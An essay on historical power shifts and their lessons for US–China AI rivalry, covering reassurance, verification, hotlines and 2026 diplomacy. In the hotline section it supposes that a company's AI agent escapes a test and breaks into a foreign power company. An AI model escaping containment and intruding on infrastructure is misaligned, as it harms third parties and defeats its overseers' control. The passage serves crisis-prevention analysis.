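Under its naval laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, thought such a fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while earlier battleships could fire four. Its steam turbines also made it faster. Abbatiello (2016) writes in *Dreadnought, HMS* that the ship made all other battleships obsolete. Most of those were British. Suppose Britain had 40 old battleships and Germany had 20. If only new ships count, and Britain builds four a year while Germany builds three, after three years Britain has 12 and Germany has nine. Britain's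 lead has shrunk from 2:1 to 4:3. Critics blamed Admiral John Fisher, who led the project, for throwing away Britain's advantage. But American, Italian and Japanese planners were already working on similar ships, so Britain would probably have lost that advantage anyway.

Britain could count finished ships but had to guess how many Germany would build. In March 1909 British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, because they suspected it was secretly speeding up construction. When that date came, Germany had nine. The suspicion had some basis, since Tirpitz, the German naval secretary, had promised contracts for two ships before the German parliament approved the money. The British cabinet had been arguing over whether to start four ships or six that year, and it ordered eight. Officials had treated Germany's capacity to build ships as a forecast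 of its fleet, as American officials later did with Soviet bombers and missiles.

British leaders correctly saw the German fleet as directed against them. Tirpitz badly misjudged Britain. He expected concessions, but Britain built more ships and moved closer to France and Russia. German leaders also feared a surprise attack on their fleet. This fear was exaggerated but had some basis, since Fisher had suggested such an attack to King Edward VII, who was appalled.

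Talks between Britain and Germany on limiting their navies failed in 1912. Britain wanted a cheaper way to stay ahead, and Tirpitz, Germany's naval secretary, could block any compromise. By then Britain had effectively won the naval race. When war began in 1914, it had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, or 45 to 26 counting ships under construction. 1914-1918-online concludes that the race made the two countries more hostile but did not cause the decision to go to war.

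HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, but Britain recovered its naval lead because it still had the shipyards and tax revenue to build new ones. A new training method could similarly wipe out a country's lead in AI models, but that country would be well placed to regain it if it had more chips and electricity than its rivals.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

By 1914 German leaders were more worried about Russia's army than Britain's navy. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and announced a large military expansion in 1913. According to the Belfer Center, the Russian army was expected to be three times the size of Germany's in 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks. The German war plan assumed Russia would need six weeks, during which Germany would defeat France before turning east. German leaders therefore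 expected the plan to become unworkable within about three years.

They measured this threat fairly well, since railways and army budgets are hard to hide. They were less accurate about how long Russia could fight. Its army suffered a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg in August 1914, and revolution overthrew the tsar in 1917. The war helped cause the revolution, so these events do not prove that Russia would have stayed weak without a war.

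Scholars disagree about how deliberately Germany's leaders went to war in 1914. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that they deliberately risked a major war to expand German power. Dale Copeland argues that Germany correctly expected to decline and started a preventive war. Gottlieb von Jagow, Germany's foreign minister, recalled that the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged a preventive war in the spring of 1914, while Germany could still win. Jagow wrote this down only after the war, when German officials had reasons to blame one another.

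Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) gives more weight to misjudgements in several capitals. When Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia on 5 July 1914, its leaders thought Russia might stay out and hoped Britain would remain neutral. On the night of 29 July, after a British warning, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept limits on its attack. He would have had little reason to do so if he had wanted a war with Britain, France and Russia from the start. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Woosang Kim and James Morrow argue more generally that such wars start small, and that governments would not begin them if they foresaw how far the fighting would spread.

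Scholars similarly disagree about Germany's military expectations before the First World War. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* attributes the war partly to Germany's overconfidence that it could defeat France quickly, and warns that an advantage in AI could lead states to make the same mistake. But the political scientist Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that German planners expected a long and difficult war and chose it anyway.

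The two accounts explain different parts of Germany's decision in 1914. Fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917, which rested on a broadly accurate forecast, helps explain why Berlin was willing to take a large risk. The hope that Russia or Britain would stay out helps explain why it thought the risk was acceptable. Better information about the Russian army might have made German leaders more anxious to act, whereas an earlier and clearer British warning might have restrained them.

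### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

In 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and got about 80% of its oil from the United States. Washington had already restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal. When Japan moved troops into southern Indochina in July, Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch colonial government in the East Indies took similar steps.

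The freeze did not formally ban oil sales to Japan, which could still apply for licences, and Roosevelt had told his cabinet that he wanted to keep some oil flowing. But Japan also needed permission to pay with its frozen dollars, and a committee in which Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, had the leading role kept refusing it. Roosevelt spent part of August at sea to meet Winston Churchill. He and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, understood by early September that Japan was getting no oil, but by then they thought easing the restrictions would look weak.

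Some historians, including Irvine Anderson, therefore attribute the full embargo largely to officials who went further than Roosevelt had intended. Waldo Heinrichs argues instead that Roosevelt wanted it, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Japan's leaders could see only that the oil had stopped, and they concluded that the United States, Britain and the Dutch were jointly strangling their country. Beijing similarly treated the affiliates rule of 2025 as a decision by the whole American government.

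In 1941, Japan's leaders had unusually good estimates of how quickly their position was weakening. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that oil reserves would last two years, or 18 months in a war. Japanese planners knew that the US Congress had approved an enormous naval expansion in 1940. They calculated that their fleet, then about 70% as strong as the American one, would be 50% as strong in 1943 and 30% as strong in 1944. That summer, a government research institute simulated the war and predicted that Japan would lose.

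These figures support the view that Tokyo read its situation accurately. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that Japan's decision to go to war was a calculated choice between bad options, because Washington would restore trade only if Japan gave up much of its empire. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and then hold out until the Americans tired of fighting.

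That hope was a serious misreading of American resolve, which the attack on Pearl Harbor made much stronger. Japanese leaders may also have misread Hull's note of 26 November, which demanded that Japan withdraw from China. They took China to include Manchuria, which Japan had occupied since 1931, but the note did not say so. The Americans misread Japan as well. Acheson later admitted that Washington had foreseen Japanese hostility but not the "incredibly high risks" that General Hideki Tojo's government would take.

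China-US Focus notes that historians still disagree about how far American pressure caused Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Tokyo had chosen to expand in China long before the embargo. It was also right that Japan's relative power would decline, and even perfect communication would not have changed that. The misreadings mattered most in whether the two governments could reach a deal. If Tokyo had understood that the United States would fight to the end, even a humiliating withdrawal should have looked better than war.

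### Britain gives way to the United States

The United States overtook Britain with much less danger, although the change in power was at least as large. American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, and American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. British officials saw the change clearly. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote in 1901 that the Americans could gradually build a fleet larger than Britain's and that he would avoid quarrelling with them if he possibly could.

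War had seemed possible a few years earlier. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and threatened to enforce a border decided by the United States. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told a colleague in January 1896 that a future war with America had become "something more than a possibility". Britain agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal gave it most of the disputed land. Over the next few years Britain also accepted American control of a future canal across Central America and lost most of a dispute over Alaska's border.

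Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, understood the logic of preventive war. He wrote with regret that Britain could have reduced American power by intervening in the Civil War of the 1860s, but that such a chance would not come again. By 1900, attacking the United States would have put Canada at risk and left Britain more exposed to Germany. By giving way, Britain lost influence in a region that mattered less to it than Europe or India.

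Supporters of power transition theory instead think peace held because the United States was satisfied with the trading order Britain had built and wanted only a larger share of its benefits. Steve Chan doubts that this saves the theory and points out how tense relations had been. The explanation relies on hindsight, because Cleveland's government did not sound satisfied in 1895. British calculations about Canada and Germany are better documented and would have favoured restraint even if American intentions had been less friendly.

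### Chips in the 1980s and cotton machines before them

In 1986 Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales. American manufacturers accused them of selling memory chips below cost and of keeping foreigners out of Japan's market. A Pentagon advisory panel warned in early 1987 that American weapons might come to depend on foreign chips.

The United States and Japan signed a semiconductor agreement in September 1986. Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost, and a confidential letter mentioned an expectation that foreign companies would win over 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. American officials treated this as a commitment. Japanese officials said it was only the American industry's hope, which Tokyo would encourage. In April 1987 Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and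 power tools. He lifted some of them within months as Japanese pricing changed. The foreign share reached 20% in late 1992, after a new agreement.

Both sides could measure chip sales well, but many Americans greatly overestimated Japan's future strength. The dispute stayed limited largely because Japan relied on American troops for its defence. It had little reason to fear that the United States would use a lead in chips to threaten its survival. China has no such alliance with the United States, so the case is weak evidence that a dispute over AI chips would stay peaceful. It is better evidence that an ambiguous promise can cause a new quarrel, because both governments believed they were keeping the agreement.

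Britain had tried much earlier to stop textile technology from spreading. From the late eighteenth century it banned exports of the machinery, and until 1824 it also forbade skilled workers to take their knowledge abroad. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in England, still left for the United States in 1789 and helped build a successful mill in Rhode Island the next year. William Cockerill, another English mechanic, built textile machines in what is now Belgium, and his family's company became a major competitor. Smugglers also took machines abroad in parts.

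British textile manufacturers wanted the ban to keep machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell abroad, much as Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chip exports today. From 1825 officials licensed many machinery exports but kept restrictions on the most important textile machines. They could not measure how much machinery the restrictions stopped, because smugglers hid their trade. Parliament ended the ban in 1843, by which time several countries had machine industries of their own.

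Britain remained the leading industrial power for decades despite the leaks. The ban may also have slowed some countries that lacked skilled mechanics. Modern chip plants are much harder to copy than cotton mills, but AI methods can spread through people and files. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a similar argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from very secure AI laboratories and that rivals would stay close behind.

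### The Soviet decline

The shift that ended the Cold War was a decline in Soviet power, though the Belfer Center's case file treats the conflict mainly as the rise of the Soviet Union. In the 1960s, Paul Samuelson's widely used economics textbook projected that Soviet output would overtake American output by the mid-1980s. The CIA later noticed that Soviet growth was slowing, but many economists think it still overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. Soviet leaders knew more about the economy's problems, and the KGB computer used in Operation RYaN already showed their country falling behind.

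The logic of preventive war gave Moscow a reason to act before it became weaker. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, instead reduced the rivalry with the United States. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Political scientists call such a move a costly signal, because a government planning to attack would be unwilling to give up those forces. The new American president, George H.W. Bush, remained cautious and spent several months reviewing policy. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

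Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Moscow with few attractive alternatives to retreat. Robert English and other scholars stress the new ideas that Gorbachev and his advisers brought to foreign policy. Decline explains why Moscow needed to save money, but it had not forced earlier Soviet leaders to give up Eastern Europe. Hardliners who opposed Gorbachev's reforms attempted a coup in August 1991, and a leader who shared their views might have used much more force.

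Nuclear weapons made retreat safer for the Soviet Union. However weak its economy became, it could still destroy any country that invaded it. Its leaders could therefore lose allies and influence without expecting to lose a war for survival, an assumption Japan's leaders could not make in 1941.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Speed of the shift | Measurement | Reading of intentions | What mattered most |
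|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery ban, to 1843 | Decades | Poor on smuggling | Commercial rivalry | Skilled workers moved abroad |
| Britain and the United States, from 1895 | Decades | Good | Tense, then mostly friendly | Concessions were cheap for Britain |
| Anglo-German naval race | About eight years from 1906 | Good on finished ships, poor on future ones | Hostile on both sides | Britain could outspend Germany |
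| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Three years expected | Good on troops, poor on endurance | Hostile, with false hopes of a limited war | Germany feared waiting |
| Japan, 1941 | Three years expected | Good on ships and oil | Each misjudged the other's resolve | Japan would not give up its empire |
| American–Japanese chip dispute | About ten years | Good on sales, poor on the future | Trade promises misunderstood | The two were allies |
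| Soviet decline, 1985–91 | Six years | Poor | Suspicious, then more trusting | Gorbachev chose retreat |

A fast shift in power did not always lead to war, since the Soviet Union lost its position in six years without attacking anyone. Nor did accurate measurement always preserve peace. Japan's planners saw the future balance much more clearly than American analysts saw the Soviet economy, and this gave them a reason to act soon. These cases support Fearon's distinction between misreading a rival and fearing a future that one reads correctly. Inspections might have prevented the British scare of 1909, but they would have confirmed Japan's fear of the American fleet.

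The declining states that stayed at peace generally had less to lose by waiting, which fits the bargaining model. Britain gave up influence in the Americas, and the Soviet Union kept a nuclear force that protected its territory. German and Japanese leaders, by contrast, expected to lose their position as great powers. But seven cases are too few to separate this explanation from others, such as the character of the leaders, shared political values or the presence of another enemy. Scholars also know how each case ended, so they may notice the causes that fit the outcome.

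Only the chip dispute and the Soviet decline took place after 1945, and only the Soviet case involved nuclear-armed rivals. Even if each had carried a 50% chance of war, both would have ended peacefully one time in four. Two peaceful outcomes are encouraging, but they are little evidence of the size of the risk. The wars of 1914 and 1941 are also poor guides to how nuclear powers behave, because none of the governments involved expected an attack to destroy its own cities within hours.

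Historical comparisons can still help where the technologies differ. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that differences can be as useful as similarities, because they show which old solutions will fail. In 1912, British officials could correct the 1909 forecast of Germany's fleet by counting its ships, but nobody can count a rival's secret AI models that way.

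## Measures that reduce misreading

A government trying to avoid misjudging a rival's AI needs different measures depending on what it is unsure about. Counting the rival's chips gives a rough estimate of its strength but little information about its aims. A hotline can keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it won't reassure a government that expects to be helpless against its rival in five years.

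### Doubts about capability

A government learns most about a rival's strength when the rival lets it check. Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged data on their forces twice a year and carried out more than 300 inspections. These checks worked, and neither side had to plan for hundreds of missiles that did not exist, as Washington had in the late 1950s. But inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 amid a separate dispute over the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

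The closest equivalent for AI is compute accounting. Chipmakers would record every advanced AI chip they sell, owners would declare where each one is, and inspectors would check those declarations. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so owners could later prove the snapshots came from a declared project. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. If a state secretly used 2% of its declared chips for something else, checking 150 at random would catch at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

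Sampling misses chips that a state never declared. If the world had five million advanced AI chips and the records were accurate to within 2%, 100,000 could be missing without anyone noticing, roughly enough for one of the largest training clusters.

A chip count also corrects the smaller of two errors. In the earlier worked example, a perfect count would only reduce the analysts' combined error from a factor of about 3.7 to 3. Reliable test results that halved the error about the engineers' efficiency, from a factor of 3 to 1.5, would reduce the combined error to about 2.2 without a better chip count. Governments that want to understand each other's AI may therefore gain more from sharing test results than from counting chips. Sharing results is also less intrusive than inspecting data centres.

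Advance notice of major AI models would reduce surprise. Since 1988, an agreement has required Washington and Moscow to warn each other at least 24 hours before testing a long-range missile, and China gave Washington some notice before it fired one into the Pacific in September 2024. But a warning has to reach the right people. Norway gave weeks of notice before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach Russian radar operators. They mistook the rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike.

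A government could tell its rival that a much more capable AI model was about to come into use and how it had scored on tests of cyberattack skills. The notice would have to cover use inside companies and armed forces, because the strongest models can stay private for weeks. Early notice could also invite sabotage, since a government that learns in March that a rival's new model will be ready in May knows how long it has to interfere. Giving a few days' notice after training is complete would still prevent surprise and leave little time for sabotage.

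Because civilian and military AI look alike, Vaynman and Volpe propose common standards for telling them apart, rather than limits on AI. Leading states and companies would set these standards together as an "AI cartel". According to Kreps and colleagues, the standards could include verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems, help with the cost of compliance and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

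The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 used a similar idea. Negotiators wanted each side to be able to tell bombers that carried cruise missiles from those that did not, so the US Air Force gave its missile-carrying B-52Gs rounded panels where the wings met the body, which Soviet satellites could photograph. Software is much easier to disguise than a bomber, because an army can run an unmarked copy of a civilian model. Separate hardware would therefore be more convincing than watermarks. It would also be expensive, and both Washington and Beijing currently want their armed forces to use more commercial AI. Under the cartel, they would give up some of that advantage so that others could read them more easily.

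### Doubts about intent

A government can try to prove peaceful aims by doing something that an aggressive government would not do. Egyptian president Anwar Sadat did this when he visited Jerusalem in November 1977, four years after Egypt had attacked Israel. His foreign minister resigned over the trip, and the Arab League later suspended Egypt. Few Israelis thought a leader planning another war would accept those consequences. Israel also relied on the 1979 peace treaty, which kept most Egyptian forces out of the Sinai peninsula, and foreign observers have monitored compliance since 1982. The peace survived Sadat's assassination in 1981 and several later changes of government in Cairo.

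Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could reassure its rivals in a similar way before it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The strategy, which they call restraint, is to show that the country would not threaten other states' survival even if AI made that easy. They classify costly signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
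|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | The expense of calling up troops |
| Installment | Later | No | Running a military base abroad for years |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its promise | Loss of reputation after breaking a public pledge |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, by keeping its promise | A deposit held by someone else |

Sunk and installment costs, which a state cannot avoid or recover, work badly as reassurance here because an aggressive government has even more reason to bear them. Suppose a state is about to pull far ahead of its rival, and avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 points to it. A restrained government gains nothing else by calming the rival, so it would give up at most 50 points to do so. An aggressive government also expects to gain 100 points by exploiting its lead later, so it would give up as many as 150. The rival therefore learns nothing about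 which kind of government it faces when it sees the state give up 50 points.

A refundable deposit of 120 points would work better in this example. A restrained government would keep its promise and get the deposit back. An aggressive government would do the same, because exploiting its lead would gain it 100 points but forfeit the 120-point deposit. The rival would therefore not need to know the government's motives.

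Tying hands relies on reputation instead of money. The president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would bring criticism at home and distrust abroad. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it, and a country with overwhelming power would need other countries' trust less.

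### Fear of future power

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with promises about a future in which one state is far stronger. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's new power can give it more reason to break an old promise. If AI raised the value of exploiting a lead from 100 points to 1,000, the deposit backing the promise would also have to exceed 1,000, and losing it might matter little to a country that had grown much richer. The second is that whoever held the deposit would have to keep it from a country that no one could coerce. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but they class deposits of this kind as speculative.

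The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that governments change. If each new administration has a 90% chance of being restrained, there is only about a 73% chance that the next three all will be. A signal of what today's president wants doesn't show what a successor will want. A deposit is more reliable because the next president would also lose the money. Regular diplomacy also helps a little, since it lets a rival update its view of each new government.

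The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ran into both difficulties. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race, which the Americans had the money to win. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction, if the others also made cuts. The treaty fixed the three countries' tonnage in these ships at a ratio of 5:5:3 and stopped most new construction for ten years. It also banned new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. Members had to tell one another when they began building a replacement ship and how large it would be.

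Japan got a better ratio than it could have expected from an unrestricted race, and the United States gave up much of the advantage that Japan feared. That comes close to solving a commitment problem, because the United States destroyed ships as well as promising not to use them. But it kept its shipyards and its larger economy, so Japan still had reason to fear its future power.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so countries competed to build them until another treaty limited them in 1930. Some countries also cheated. When the damaged Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar in 1936, British officials found that it was well over the weight limit. Officers who thought the ratio humiliating had also taken control of Japan's navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. A limit on large AI training runs could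 fail in similar ways. Laboratories might put more effort into better methods or into running existing models for longer, and a new government might reject terms that its predecessor had accepted.

Patell and Guest's most ambitious proposal is a "foreclosure guarantee", in which the United States would ensure that its AI systems either could not help it destroy another state's independence or would refuse to do so. Developers could start by writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Chips could also enforce limits on what models can do, but the technology may be several years away.

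A full guarantee faces serious technical problems. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training. A rival would have to verify that the models it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Even a model that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then used for weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A technique that made AI keep its principles permanently could also lock in bad ones.

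Reassurance does not have to be perfect or permanent, however, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or expect to catch up within a few years. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weak measures, which might keep a government's fear below the point where it would attack. This seems reasonable for the levels of fear that governments show today, but it would be much less reliable in the most worrying case, where everyone agrees that one country is about to gain overwhelming power.

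Mueller's three strategies (denial, punishment and reassurance) address the same fear by changing what a state would gain or lose by attacking AGI development. The strategies can interfere with each other. Kreps and colleagues list concealing AGI facilities as a method of denial and openness as a method of reassurance. A country that hides its data centres makes them harder to hit, but also gives its rival more reason to speculate about what they contain. Threats of punishment can also undo reassurance if the rival reads them as preparation for war.

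The RAND strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout avoids much of this conflict because it relies on resilience, which works without secrecy. A company could keep spare power transformers, store copies of its models in several places and practise moving work between data centres. This gives a country less reason to act quickly than a policy of deterring rivals by threatening sabotage. If losing a data centre would set a country back two years, its leaders would be under pressure to strike back at once, but if it would set them back only two weeks, they could take a month to find out whether the cause was an attack or a faulty cable. Resilience therefore makes misreading less dangerous even when it doesn't make the rival easier to read. However, the extra copies would give spies more places to steal a model from.

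### Accidents in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried written messages so that translators could check the text and leaders had time to think before answering. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake during their war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying.

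Governments can still lie over a hotline or refuse to answer it. In December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to tell President Jimmy Carter that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops, and Carter did not believe him. In February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, but Beijing declined.

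The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement let the American and Soviet navies deal with accidents before leaders had to discuss them. Their warships had often raced at each other, and their aircraft had flown low over the other side's ships. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required signals before certain manoeuvres and brought the two navies together every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, but the agreement did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the Soviet Union claimed the right to keep them out of its coastal waters and the United States claimed the right to pass through. China and the United States adopted similar rules in 2014, but dangerous encounters continued, partly because China objects to any American ships or aircraft operating near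 its coast.

Navies could extend such rules to AI by marking vessels that steer themselves and telling each other how those vessels respond when another ship comes close. Without this information, a captain may be unable to tell a software fault from a threat.

A hotline for AI incidents would help most if its messages contained something that an attacker would not want to reveal. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials initially see a 50% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. If an attacker would send such a message 80% of the time and an innocent government 95% of the time, their estimate falls only to about 46%. But suppose the message also explains how to find the agent and shut it down. If an attacker would reveal this only 10% of the time and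 an innocent government 80% of the time, their estimate falls to about 11%. The hotline therefore needs engineers as well as diplomats, and the company has to share what it knows within hours.

### Predictable economic measures

Export controls cause less misreading when the target country can predict them, and narrow controls give it less reason to suspect an attack on its whole economy. But narrow rules with fixed limits are easy to get around. Nvidia designed chips just below the American thresholds, and when Washington tightens the rules in response, the change looks to China like a broken promise. A published formula could reduce this problem. If Washington always allowed chips with up to a tenth of the performance of the best American chip, the limit would rise as the technology improved, and Chinese companies could plan for it. American policy before 2022 was closer to this, since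 officials aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

The drawback of advance warning is that companies can stockpile. If Chinese companies were buying 50,000 of a chip each month, three months' public notice would let them buy at least 150,000 more before the rule took effect. Explaining a rule privately to Beijing a few days ahead would allow much less stockpiling, and could clarify which companies the rule covers and why it is coming out just before a summit. Washington could have done this before the affiliates rule that set off the clash of 2025, although Beijing might still have retaliated.

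If a government states its conditions for lifting sanctions, the target can see that changing its conduct would end them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran listed the steps Iran had to take and the sanctions that would then end. Inspectors confirmed the steps in January 2016, and the sanctions ended the same day. This arrangement worked until the American government changed. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the agreement, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. Washington could offer more licences for chip exports to China if buyers let inspectors confirm that earlier shipments were where they should be. Beijing could meet that condition without giving up AI. If the condition were that China stop modernising its army, Chinese officials would reasonably conclude that the controls were permanent.

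### What openness gives away

Governments that share a list of every large data centre also give rivals a list of targets. They could exchange totals instead of addresses, but totals are harder to check. Test results carry a similar risk, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could teach a rival to do the same. Scores and general methods are safer to share than working attacks.

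Sharing some kinds of knowledge makes a rival safer without making it much stronger. In 1962 John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to build its own. Methods for containing AI agents could be shared for the same reason, although better control also lets a company use its agents more widely.

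If the United States and China exchanged results for their unreleased models, Beijing would probably learn more than Washington, because many of the best Chinese models are already public and the best American ones are not. China could balance this by revealing how many advanced chips its factories make, which is harder for Washington to find out.

The objection that reassurance rewards pressure is strongest when the reassurance comes straight after a threat. If Washington relaxes chip controls because Beijing has cut off minerals, Beijing has good reason to cut them off again. Publishing the conditions for relaxation beforehand helps because any relaxation then follows from those conditions rather than from the threat. Patell and Guest also argue that the purpose of restraint is to spare the United States a very destructive war, not to do an adversary a favor. They point out that during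 the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. Their argument is convincing if the rival is mainly afraid, but weaker if the rival wants to expand and would use the time gained to prepare.

### US–China AI diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to check compliance, but it gave both militaries a public standard that officials could cite against plans to automate a launch.

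Talks resumed in a different setting under Trump. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using an established forum saves time, but a trade quarrel could then interrupt the AI talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relations.

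At their September summit, Trump and Xi made the dialogue official and agreed on the channel for AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) uses "AI" where the American text uses "SI". In an emergency, an American warning about an "SI incident" might concern an ordinary coding agent, but a Chinese official could take it to mean that a far more powerful system was out of control.

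In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a useful start, since Chinese and American tests of the same model have given very different results. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

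The main result on AI at Shenzhen was an understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a drone that chooses its own target. Xinhua reported Xi's position more generally, as a call for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

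The understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which is limited to nuclear weapons. It is also harder to verify, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds. It may be most useful as a starting point for more specific rules, such as a ban on AI agents entering networks that control nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Putin also discussed nuclear arms together in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (Associated Press, 2026) said the meeting could prove historic or be quickly forgotten.

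Other countries have a stake in these arrangements but little say in them. China supports talks with Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He hopes to negotiate it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia but not Taiwan.

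Washington and Beijing could improve their incident channel much sooner. They could name the officials at each end, agree on a few examples of incidents that require a call, and send regular test messages, all without revealing anything about their models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
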